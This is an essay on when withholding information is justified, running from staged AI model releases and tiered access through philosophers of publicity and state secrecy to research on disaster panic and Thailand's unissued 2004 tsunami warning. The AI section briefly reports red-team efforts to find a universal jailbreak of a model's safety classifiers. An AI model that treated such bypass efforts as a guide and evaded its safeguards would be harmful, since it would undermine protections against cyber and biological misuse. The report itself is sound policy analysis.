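In 2019 OpenAI borrowed the language of software disclosure for GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text from a sentence or two. On 14 February it described the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million. It also withheld the training code and the full dataset. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and fraudulent messages.

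It then released larger versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. Between releases, it gave some outside researchers early access and looked for signs of misuse.

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but its other findings were less comforting. People surveyed by Cornell University researchers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI did not think that was good enough to rely on alone.

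The staged release probably does not explain the lack of misuse. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also set out to copy it, but decided not to publish after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His restraint made little difference once two other people had judged the risk differently, as one would expect from the unilateralist's curse. No flood of machine-written propaganda followed the Brown copy, so GPT-2 was probably less useful to propagandists than OpenAI had feared.

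OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer security practice of keeping a flaw quiet until someone fixes it. Within weeks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the analogy "fundamentally useless". OpenAI had given no date or plan for releasing the full model. There was also no maker to notify or patch to wait for, because the weakness lay in how people read. EFF argued that if the risk was to society, society had to hear about it to deal with it. Waiting would make matters worse, it said, because other powerful institutions would reproduce the work while most people still didn't understand it.

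OpenAI published everything within nine months, but EFF was right about its position in February, when it had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. EFF also noticed that OpenAI gave a few journalists access to the full model before it published the research. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed, while most academics had only a smaller model and a bullet-point list of risks. EFF wanted OpenAI to give researchers the full model and to consult outsiders before making such decisions. The later stages of the release partly met the first request.

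### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The analogy was much better seven years later, because the models themselves could find software flaws. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

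Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic expected others to have such models before long, so it was trying to give defenders more time and did not claim that secrecy could last.

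It handled the flaws themselves in the usual way, describing some that the makers had already patched and promising to describe the rest once they were fixed. For many of the unpatched ones it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but once the text is published anyone can check that it matches. This makes it easy to prove later what one knew and when. Wasil and colleagues had recommended something similar for AI laboratories, storing sensitive findings in time-stamped private archives.

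Patches by the makers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux are good evidence that the danger was real. It is less clear that the restriction reduced the danger, though the case is better than for bird flu or GPT-2. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and announced the addition of about 150 organisations. A later attacker cannot use any flaw the partners repaired. But flaws take longer to fix than to find, and Anthropic chose which organisations got the head start.

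Later that month the company moved from restricting a whole model to restricting some of its uses. It launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users, both built on the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI systems detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said in April that wider release would have to wait for safeguards like these, and it now judged them strong enough. Outside bug hunters had found no universal "jailbreak", a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every such trick, so it aims to make them slow and expensive.

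This kind of tiered access suits the hazard argument because it keeps the dangerous part from the few who might misuse it and gives everyone else most of the benefit. By Anthropic's figures, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions set off the safeguards. But the losses are uneven. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, even when a biologist without special approval was doing ordinary work. The safeguards also covered attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models. Anthropic says it worries that such copies could lack safeguards, which is a hazard argument, but it would have a commercial reason to stop them anyway.

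Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then had to take the two models offline under a US government order it disputed. Anthropic was later able to restore them. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security concerns, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

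OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group included around 20 companies. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the normal procedure because it "keeps the best tools from users" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive) and from the people who defend computer systems. It planned a general release within weeks.

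The GPT-5.6 case is the hardest of these to assess. Anthropic had named the kind of harm it feared and shown examples that others could check, but the public heard only that officials had security concerns about GPT-5.6, which is too vague to test. The request to the company was described as "voluntary", but the same government had forced a competitor's models offline shortly before, so the company may not have felt free to refuse.

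By autumn, tiered access had become Anthropic's standing arrangement. In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also withholds other things, including models it uses only internally, and those raise different questions from a product whose restrictions are published.

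### Danger as a sales pitch

A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also telling customers how powerful it is. A summer 2026 blog post, *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, called the government's restrictions a coup for the AI industry, because the models would come out eventually and buyers would want what nobody had been allowed to have. GPT-2 got far more press than a text generator normally would. Scarcity can also support a high price. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost users two and a half times what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost at their June launch.

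The software developer Simon Willison thought it was reasonable to restrict Mythos Preview to trusted partners, although this left him without access. He found the security risks credible and thought the extra time for defenders justified the wait.

The better reply to the objection is that a claim can be good advertising and also true, so it should be checked against evidence the company doesn't control. There was some for Mythos, because the maintainers of other organisations' software had examined the reported flaws and repaired them. There was very little for GPT-2 at first, which is why EFF's complaint about the missing risk assessment mattered more than any suspicion about publicity. Talk of danger can also backfire as marketing because it gives governments a reason to hold up a launch, and OpenAI plainly disliked having GPT-5.6 held up.

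The same blog post raises a second concern, which I think is more serious. A government that can delay a model for security reasons could use the delay to press for changes in what the model tells people about politics. The post offers no evidence that this has happened. But outsiders could not easily tell if it did, and the government could cite the hazard argument as a respectable reason for the delay either way.

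### "Society needs time to adapt"

People who argue for withholding information because others could misuse it often end up saying that society needs time to adapt. This can still be the same argument if "society" means the engineers who maintain Linux and "adapt" means repairing a list of flaws. Those engineers have a specific task, and they get the information early.

At other times the phrase refers to the state of mind of the general public. In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the public would need to become more sceptical of text they find online. In 2012 the WHO's experts wanted the bird flu papers delayed, partly to allow a review of laboratory safety and partly so that someone could first explain to the public why the studies mattered. Explaining the studies would not deter a terrorist, so the second reason was about how ordinary people would react. That makes it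 a readiness argument, and it needs the same kind of evidence as any other readiness argument.

Coverage of Mythos shifted in a similar way. SecurityWeek took the word "Preview" in the model's name to refer partly to "the market's readiness to receive it". Anthropic's own case was about attackers, but part of it also has no clear end. Once someone patches a flaw, that flaw is no longer a reason for secrecy. But Anthropic also wrote that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while models would improve a great deal within months. If the aim is to wait until software in general is safe, there will always be a newer model and more flaws, and the wait could go on indefinitely.

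The two versions also call for opposite treatment of the public. Hiding an unpatched software flaw from users does them little harm if they could do nothing about it. But when the danger is that people will believe machine-written lies, they have to learn not to believe them, and for that they need to see such text.

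## The case for openness, and for secrecy under outside checks

The people who withhold information usually also decide when to release it, and critics of secrecy object to this in two ways. Some think governments should tell the public what they know by default and justify every exception. Others accept many secrets, as long as the public has a say in which kinds are allowed and an outsider checks how officials use them. The word "transparency" covers both views, but they lead to different conclusions about, for example, a closed cabinet meeting, which the second group can accept with little regret.

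### Policies that survive an announcement

Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known test in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its "maxim", the rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. He reasoned that if I have to hide my plan because everyone would oppose it, they must oppose it because it threatens them all with injustice.

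Several of his examples come from diplomacy. In one, a ruler signs a treaty while privately reserving the right to break it whenever the state's safety seems to require that. If the ruler announced this rule, nobody would sign. In another, a large state plans to annex a small one that separates its provinces. If it announced the plan, the small states would unite against it or other powers would fight it for the territory.

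Kant's publicity test can condemn a policy but can't show that one is just. Kant saw that a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that the stronger a despot is, the more of his policies therefore pass. Kant even used the test to condemn rebellion against tyrants. He argued that a people setting up a state could not openly reserve the right to revolt, whereas the ruler can openly threaten rebels with death.

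Kant's test is still useful against some forms of the readiness argument. Suppose a ministry's rule is to call radiation levels normal whenever the truth would frighten people. This rule fails the test, because if the ministry published it, its reassurances would calm nobody. But a ministry could announce that it spends six hours checking any alarming reading before releasing it. The checking would still work, even if people complained about the delay.

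### Bentham's replies about the incompetent public

The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wanted legislators to face a real public. Around the time of the French Revolution, he drafted "Of Publicity", a chapter in an essay on how parliaments should conduct their business. *Utility and Democracy*, a study of his politics, relies on an English text retranslated from his editor's French, so the wording is not all Bentham's.

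Bentham wanted assemblies to publish their debates and votes because he thought powerful people are strongly tempted to abuse their power and behave better when watched. He thought publication would also help voters choose their representatives and let the assembly learn from outsiders. He even wrote, as Tyler quotes him in *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy*, that tyranny would vanish from the earth if only people knew enough about it.

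Bentham answered the objection that the public is an incompetent judge because most people are ignorant and ruled by their passions. He was willing to suppose that not one person in a hundred could form an enlightened opinion on what a parliament debates. He still thought the objection had no force, because only a nation of philosophers could suspend its judgement until it had the evidence. In his view, people will judge their rulers anyway, and secrecy only deprives them of the means to judge well.

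He then asked whom publicity could harm. Most people pay so little attention to politics that it would hardly affect them. Others borrow their opinions from people they trust. The remaining few judge for themselves, but they already do so on poor information, so the true documents should improve their opinions and, in turn, those of the people who rely on them.

Bentham also thought the objection was circular. In his parody, the rulers tell the people they can't judge because they are ignorant, then add, "you shall remain ignorant, that you may be incapable of judging". A promise to inform the public once it is ready can be circular in the same way, if the public needs the information to become ready.

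The argument about borrowed opinions is the most doubtful. It assumes that people who judge for themselves do better with more documents, and that everyone else borrows opinions from the right people. Neither assumption held for the hacked climate emails of 2009, which led critics to see fraud where there was none. Bentham's point that people judge even when officials stay silent is harder to answer.

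Bentham opposed secrecy as the normal system of government because he regarded it as an "instrument of conspiracy". But he made exceptions where publicity would help an enemy, hurt innocent people needlessly or punish guilty ones too harshly. He also generally favoured secret ballots, because open voting can expose voters to pressure from private interests.

### Rawls and Bok

John Rawls applied publicity to the basic principles of a society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people have to choose principles of justice that everyone will know, and everyone will also know that the others accept them. *Publicity in morality* notes that Rawls traced the idea back through the philosopher Kurt Baier to Kant. His condition rules out Plato's noble lie, and it rules out Sidgwick's secret exceptions as part of a public conception of justice. In later work, Rawls added that the full justification for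 the principles should at least be available to anyone who wants it.

This condition is demanding, but it gives little guidance on any particular document. A state could meet it and still hide the positions of its submarines, but would fail it if its institutions depended on citizens believing something false about why they have their rights.

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok argued that people who want to deceive others should ask whether they could justify it to reasonable people, and should consider it from the position of those they would deceive. Consulting their own conscience is not enough, because people easily convince themselves. Consulting friends and colleagues is better, but they often share the same bias. This is a serious problem for official secrecy, because officials who want to withhold something usually consult other officials.

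Bok argued in *Secrets* (1983) that secrecy is not wrong in itself and that individuals need some control over what others know about them. But she was much more suspicious of secrecy combined with power. Officials therefore can't justify their own secrecy by pointing to individuals' need for privacy.

### The police raid

The main objection to publicity tests is that some good plans fail if anyone announces them in detail. If the police publish the date of a raid on the mafia, the mafiosi will hide, but that doesn't make the raid unjust.

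The usual reply is to test a more general rule. The police can say openly that they sometimes raid criminals without warning, and still catch them. But Kant never said how general the rule should be, and a vague enough rule will pass the test no matter what actions it covers. For example, "We sometimes withhold information for the public good" covers both a police raid and the KGB's silence about Chernobyl.

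The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a subtler case, in which the courts' real aim is to keep the peace, but they keep it best if people believe the aim is justice. Announcing this would defeat the purpose. But a government could safely announce a broader rule that covers the same deception: when the best way to achieve one legitimate goal is for people to believe falsely that the government is pursuing another, it should let them believe so.

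The philosopher David Luban suggests asking why publicity would defeat a plan. On his view, the defeat is a sign of injustice only if people would resist the plan at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The mafiosi have no such grounds for wanting to escape. People living under a radioactive cloud have excellent grounds for wanting to leave, so if a plan works only when they don't know about the cloud, that is a sign the plan is unjust. Luban's suggestion preserves much of the test, but someone has to decide whose resistance is justified, and a ministry that expects panic will tend to consider resistance to its own plan unjustified.

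### Deciding in public what to keep secret

Kant and Bok both allow the person with the secret to imagine the public's answer. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, wanted a real public to take part. He began with a conflict within democracy. Voters can't hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about, yet some policies they want work only in secret. Revealing such a policy in full so that voters could approve it would ruin it. Thompson named this problem after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, which people often take to mean that observing a thing disturbs it.

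Thompson discussed several ways to reduce the conflict. One is to disclose later. The US Federal Reserve, for example, publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. Later disclosure preserves some accountability, but by then the damage may be done and the officials may have left. Another way is partial secrecy, in which a government reveals a policy but hides some details. For example, drivers can know that police use unmarked cars without knowing which ones.

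Thompson's most important remedy is for the public to decide what may be secret. He called this "second-order publicity" about "first-order" secrets. The information stays hidden, but the decision to hide it must be made through an open process. For example, Parliament might debate, before any outbreak, whether health officials may delay news of one, for how long and on whose authority. That would be a better way to find out whether the public is ready than leaving officials to guess, because the public could disagree.

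Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already set out a similar criterion in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Under it, a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding the details. Citizens must be able to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and to review the details afterwards. Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), illustrates the criterion with secret prisons. A president would need the public's approval to have any, but would not have to discuss any particular prison.

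### How deep a secret is

Such rules can fail if the public has no idea what it is authorising. In *Deep Secrecy*, the American legal scholar David Pozen (2010) built on work by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele to try to measure how far a secret is from anything people could have expected. In the kind of case Scheppele had in mind, an employee faces a shallow secret if she knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her but not what anyone said. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, the secret is deep.

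A government secret rarely fits entirely into either category, because thousands of officials and millions of citizens may know different amounts about it. Pozen therefore proposed four measures of secrecy, which he illustrated with an invented Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. In 1975, a Senate committee reported on several real plots of this kind.

| Measure | The plot as a deep secret | What would make it shallower |
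|---|---|---|
| How many people know | CIA leaders and a few White House officials | The president publicly promises to remove the prime minister "by any means necessary" |
| Which people know | Intelligence officers with similar training and aims | Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, learn of the plot |
| How much outsiders know | Nothing, not even that there is something to ask about | A newspaper reports that the government is considering covert action against an unnamed leader |
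| When they know | After the killing | While officials can still call it off |

The second measure is easy to overlook. Telling a few lawyers about the plot may affect the outcome more than telling a hundred more intelligence officers, because the lawyers are likely to object that the killing is illegal. The last measure is the strictest. Pozen still counts the plot as a deep secret if the whole world hears of it a minute after the prime minister dies.

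By these measures, the secrecy around the Bank of England's 2008 loans was fairly deep, since few people knew about them and Parliament found out too late to act. It could have been deeper, because more than one institution knew and the governor's preference for covert rescues was already public.

Pozen's scheme also has to deal with generality, because no secret is deep if it is described broadly enough. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was developing weapons and hiding the details. Gutmann and Thompson nevertheless treat its wartime radiation experiments on human subjects as a deep secret. Pozen defends this classification by asking whether what people knew gave them any real notice of what officials were doing. Supporting a war gave no one reason to expect radiation experiments on people. Notice is still a matter of judgement, but unlike Kant's test, it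 gives an outsider something definite to argue about.

Shallow secrets can meet many of the needs that officials cite, including the need for frank discussion. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), the UK government argued that effective cabinet government required secrecy when it refused to disclose the minutes of meetings about military action in Iraq. Pozen replies to such arguments that people can speak freely if outsiders don't learn what they said, even if outsiders know that they met. The public knows that US Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and this doesn't seem to stop them from talking. *Secret Government* argues that legislators should also deliberate behind closed doors, but only if outside mechanisms hold them to account and the right process selects them.

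Deep secrets are much harder to defend. People who don't know a secret exists can't object to it or offer useful advice, and they would struggle to request the records under a freedom of information law, because a request has to describe the records it seeks. Officials also can't argue that the public would have agreed, because they have no good way of finding out without making the secret shallower.

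### A virus that might cause panic

Pozen applies this to a case very close to the readiness argument. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovers a new virus in one part of the country but doesn't yet know how dangerous it is or how it spreads. An announcement would let people take precautions, but might also cause panic and stigmatise those who are ill. After a rigorous internal process that nobody outside the agency knows about, the CDC decides to say nothing for a while.

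Pozen accepts that this decision might look right afterwards if the virus proved harmless to most people, but he thinks it rests on two assumptions that are hard to support. The first is that officials make better decisions when nobody else can question them, although isolation tends to make groups overlook facts and reinforce their own biases. The second is that they are pursuing the right goal. The CDC knows a great deal about how the timing of a warning would affect public health, but it has no special expertise in weighing a possible panic against people's chance to protect themselves. By telling nobody, it would settle that question alone.

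Officials have options between telling nobody and telling everyone. Pozen recommends that when they can't tell the public about a plan in advance, they tell other branches of government. If that isn't feasible either, they should consult other agencies, and failing that, more people within their own. In the virus case, the CDC could tell the White House and a committee of Congress that it was delaying an announcement, and why. Either might disagree with the CDC about how frightened people would be.

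This advice lets more people in government know about a secret without necessarily telling the public anything. It will not satisfy someone who thinks people have a right to be told, because a committee in Washington knowing about the virus does not help a town near the outbreak protect itself.

### Overseers who work in secret

Sagar objects that both positions end up relying on the people they are meant to check. Before information is released, somebody has to estimate the harm it would do, and they can't do this in public without revealing it, so the job falls to the executive. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence.

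Sagar thinks Thompson's remedy has the same weakness. Even explaining why something is secret may do harm, which is why agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends such refusals where the public has debated the permitted grounds and there are procedural checks. Sagar would ask who decides whether a particular case falls under those grounds. If the executive decides, it can exempt itself from giving reasons, or give reasons too general to be useful.

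Officials can also win an argument by appealing to evidence that nobody else may see. The US attorney general Alberto Gonzales said that a warrantless surveillance programme had been "extremely helpful" in protecting the country, but that he couldn't give public examples because it was highly classified. Citizens can refuse to believe a claim like that, but they can't refute it. Sagar also points out that people who agree that some information must be secret can't consistently ignore all of it.

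One of Sagar's examples now partly weakens his argument. He noted that for half a century US governments had rejected repeated requests for even the most general information about the intelligence budget, saying it would expose "sources and methods". In October 2007, under a new law, the government published the total for that year, $43.5 billion, and it has kept publishing totals since. Congress did not have to accept the executive's estimate of the harm, though it took decades to get even this one figure released.

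The natural alternative is to let legislators or judges see the secrets on the public's behalf. Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, doubts that they can oversee secrecy well, because they lack the relevant information and can't easily tell what harm a disclosure would cause. Even if a small group in Congress had access to everything, the public would start to suspect that group, because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view" (Sagar, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books).

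The George W. Bush administration's record supports him. It often limited briefings on its most sensitive programmes to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both houses of Congress and of their intelligence committees, and tried to stop them from telling cleared staff or other members what they heard. Pozen found that these briefings led to little resistance at the time. *Live and Let Leak* (2014), a review of Sagar's book, lists secret prisons, torture and targeted killings among the policies that went ahead with little or no public input.

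Pozen would improve oversight by letting cleared staff attend the briefings and by expanding or rotating the membership. Unlike the executive's own staff, overseers from a rival party also have a motive to expose abuses. The secret court that reviews US surveillance requests approves nearly all of them. This troubles Pozen less than it troubles many critics, because the court makes officials modify some requests first, and the prospect of review makes agencies justify what they do. Both effects are plausible, but the public can't easily observe them, which is Sagar's complaint.

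If three overseers each have an even chance of noticing an abuse and work independently, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight. If they all rely on the same briefing from the agency that committed the abuse, the chance is close to one in two, and adding more overseers barely helps. Sagar is right that the public can't verify what happens in closed meetings, but it can find out whether overseers have their own staff, can demand documents and include members of the opposition. The public must still trust secret overseers who meet these conditions, but less than it would have to trust an agency that nobody oversees.

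### Leakers

Sagar concludes that in practice democracies depend heavily on leaks to discover abuses of secrecy. The great advantage of leaks over the other checks is that they don't need the executive's permission. But nobody elected the leaker, who chooses what to reveal and may have a partisan motive. If the leaker stays anonymous, the public will have trouble judging that motive. Leakers therefore exercise much the same unaccountable power over information as the officials they expose.

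Noden (2016), in *Politics*, reports that Sagar thinks a leak can be justified, but only if it meets three conditions. In outline, it should reveal wrongdoing, rest on clear evidence and not endanger national security out of proportion to what it exposes. These conditions are sensible, but the leaker is the first to decide whether a leak meets them. Appleby (2014), in *Grey zone*, a review of Sagar's book, asks how to protect whistleblowers without creating a gap in accountability.

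One reply is that leakers are less free than they seem. Pozen's *The Leaky Leviathan* examines why the US government both condemns and condones leaks. Senior officials benefit from lax enforcement, so prosecutions are rare, but a leaker still risks their career and sometimes prison. Editors also decide what to print, and have sometimes held a story for weeks or months at the government's request. These pressures restrain leakers, but they favour the wrong ones, because an official who leaks to help the administration has less to fear than one who embarrasses it.

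Leaks also tend to come late. *The Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons in 2005, perhaps four years after the agency set them up. A Justice Department memo arguing that the law against torture did not bind the president in wartime leaked nearly two years after it was written.

Pozen suspects that deep secrecy encourages leaks. Officials who object to a shallow secret can often raise their objections with others in government without exposing it, but those who object to a deep one may have nowhere to go but the press. He thinks something like this happened to Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer who called *The New York Times* about the surveillance programme that Gonzales later defended. If Pozen is right, a government that wants fewer leaks should tell more of its own officials what it is doing.

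## How people react when they are told, and when they learn they were not

The health officials in Pozen's example kept quiet about a new virus because they expected people to panic. Sociologists have been testing that expectation since the early 1950s, mostly by visiting the sites of recent fires, floods and collapses and asking survivors what they had done.

### What counts as panic

Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, found that scholars mainly use "panic" to mean either extreme and groundless fear or flight in which people drop even the strongest social rules, as when parents run from a fire without their small children. The second meaning is more useful for testing the readiness argument, because other people can observe flight.

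Jody Lanard and Peter Sandman, who advise organisations on how to talk about risk, define panic more strictly. In *Tsunami Risk Communication* (2005), they write that people panic only if they are very frightened, the fear changes what they do, and they would have acted much more wisely if calm. By this definition, a terrified person who runs out of a burning building hasn't panicked.

Panic in this sense needs unusual conditions. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four that usually have to occur together: people think they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing, fleeing looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. People who know they can't get out, such as miners behind a rockfall, tend not to panic. All four conditions can occur in a burning nightclub, but they rarely do when people hear a radio announcement about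 a virus or a reactor.

People panic less often than is commonly believed, even in nightclubs. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) describes the 1977 fire that killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room when staff told them to leave, and most filed calmly towards two side exits. Some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables once smoke and flames came in, but few fought each other to get out. Clarke thinks more of them would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

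Two years later, 11 people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati. About 25 people had fallen near the doors, and those nearby formed a barrier around them. People further back in the crowd of about 8,000 didn't know this and kept pushing. In both disasters, people were in more danger because they knew too little.

Quarantelli told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he would be hard pressed to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of panic. Clarke acknowledges exceptions, including soccer stampedes and some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm during the Second World War, and says nobody has done a full statistical survey. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, agrees that panic flight is rare in disasters but says there are too few rigorous comparative studies. The claim that panic is rare therefore rests on researchers'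 judgement after studying many disasters, not on a measured rate.

The finding also depends partly on how panic is defined. Researchers who count only unreasonable flight as panic, and who usually conclude that people had good reasons to run, will find little panic whatever people do. Mawson (2005) notes in *Understanding Mass Panic* that people usually decide in retrospect whether something was a panic, especially if many died. The definition hardly matters to the argument that the public is not ready, because drivers who flee for good reasons can block an ambulance as much as drivers who panic.

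Journalists have sometimes reported panics that barely happened, which can mislead officials who rely on news coverage to judge how the public reacts. The best-known example is the American radio play of 1938 about an invasion from Mars. According to Quarantelli, only 12 per cent of the audience thought it might be news, and the stories of people fleeing came from sensational newspaper reports. Decades later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictional bulletin about radioactive clouds from a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. A survey by Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent of the audience had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1 per cent had done anything about it, and nobody had fled.

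### What police and safety staff believe

Many people responsible for public safety expect crowds to behave badly. *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013) reports a survey of 448 people in the United Kingdom. They rated their agreement with statements such as "When there is an emergency, mass panic is inevitable" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). They also gave their views on whether the authorities should give out only minimal information about a danger.

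| Group | Number of people | Crowds panic (average) | Restrict information (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 115 | 4.07 | 2.76 |
| Civilian safety professionals | 46 | 3.86 | 3.00 |
| Football stewards | 120 | 5.77 | 3.75 |
| General public | 89 | 5.30 | 3.47 |
| Students | 78 | 5.42 | 3.38 |

The police and the safety professionals were neutral on the general claim that crowds panic, but they agreed with several parts of it, including that emotion overwhelms reason and that fear or rumour spreads by contagion. All five groups thought the emergency services were less prone to panic than the crowd. The general public had a lower opinion of crowds than the police did, so the belief in panic isn't limited to people in power.

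Every group nevertheless opposed restricting information, and the police opposed it most. This counts against explaining official secrecy simply by what officials think of the public. But individuals who believed more strongly in mass panic were more willing to restrict information, and that belief accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in their answers. The samples were not random, and the measure of support for restriction combined just two questions whose answers were weakly related, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

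People's survey answers may also differ from what their organisations do. Drury and colleagues note that some British venues announce a fire in code, such as a call for "Inspector Sands", so that customers won't know. Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime tested telling people openly, in evacuation drills at an underground station in Newcastle that they described in a 1991 paper. Passengers were slow to leave when only a bell rang. They left much faster when they heard over loudspeakers what was wrong and where to go.

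In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They drew on their own research into the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The term "elite panic" comes from this work and now usually refers to harmful things that authorities do because they fear public disorder.

New Orleans in 2005 is a clear example. Two days after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city, while people were still stranded on roofs, the mayor ordered 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters. Some looting did happen, but many of the worst reports of violence were false or exaggerated. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and a collection of such examples can't show how often authorities behave this way. Researchers who hesitate to say that a fleeing crowd panicked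 should be equally cautious about saying that the mayor did.

### The tsunami warning Thailand did not give

On the morning of 26 December 2004, a huge earthquake struck off Sumatra. Thailand's meteorological department knew about it by 8:10, roughly an hour before the first waves reached the Thai coast. Its staff discussed whether a tsunami might follow but didn't warn the public of one. According to CBS News, the tsunami killed nearly 5,400 people in Thailand.

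Lanard and Sandman quote a *Financial Times* report in which a seismologist at the department said that not every undersea earthquake causes a tsunami, and that if the department warned of one, "people will panic very much". Another official told the *Guardian* that a false alarm would have been "the death of tourism in those areas", according to Democracy Now!'s *Thailand Held Off Warning to Protect Tourism Industry* (2004). *Warning rejected to protect tourism* quotes someone at the meeting who said that hotels were nearly full and that the department "could go under" if no wave came after a warning. The department's head denied that tourism had come up.

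The staff had in mind a precedent from 1998, when Smith Thammasaroj, a former head of the department, announced that a tsunami was certain to hit Thailand at some point. *His Warning Ignored, Thai Meteorologist Now Plays Key Role* (Barta, 2005) reports that villagers thought the tsunami was imminent and ran for the hills, causing traffic accidents. The governor of Phuket at the time said that more than 10,000 tourists cancelled their trips. Officials on the island sent out pickup trucks with loudspeakers to reassure people on the beaches, and told Smith not to come to town. The former governor still defended this after the tsunami, asking, "What would you do if you were the governor?"

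The feared reaction did happen in 1998, so it is fair to count that as evidence for the readiness argument. But Smith had given no date and no instructions, so people had to guess what to do. A warning in 2004 could have been specific. Lanard and Sandman suggest telling people to go to higher ground and stay there for several hours. On one beach, a ten-year-old British girl recognised the signs of a tsunami and told her mother, who helped the hotel staff get everyone off the sand in time.

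Comparing the harms also favoured a warning, even without hindsight. If the staff had thought there was only a 1 in 20 chance of a deadly wave, and that a warning would save 500 people if it came, they could have expected a warning to save 25 lives on average. There would also have been a 95 per cent chance that the warning led only to an embarrassing and expensive day.

False alarms also do harm, because people may ignore the next warning. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes and found in 2009 that tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people in areas where the false-alarm rate had been one standard deviation higher. This is a good reason to warn carefully. But it would hardly justify silence in a country where the only recent tsunami warning was one that officials had ridiculed, because people there had not had enough warnings to grow tired of them.

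The department's other excuses were that it had only four earthquake experts on a staff of 900 and that no tsunami had struck Thailand in more than 300 years. A Thai government account in The ASEAN Magazine's *Thailand's Progress 20 Years After the Indian Ocean Tsunami* (2024) stresses that the department did announce the earthquake and that no tsunami warning system existed. Smith's explanation, quoted in Fox News' *Thai Predicted Tsunami, No One Listened*, was that the staff feared being blamed for a wrong forecast.

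Four days after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the Indian government warned that aftershocks might cause another. Tens of thousands of people moved away from the coast, with some jostling and a few traffic accidents. No wave came, and newspapers wrote that people had panicked. Lanard and Sandman point out that reporters had praised tourists for doing the same thing on 26 December. People who flee are judged by whether the danger arrives, so officials who read the news coverage will keep finding evidence that warnings cause panic.

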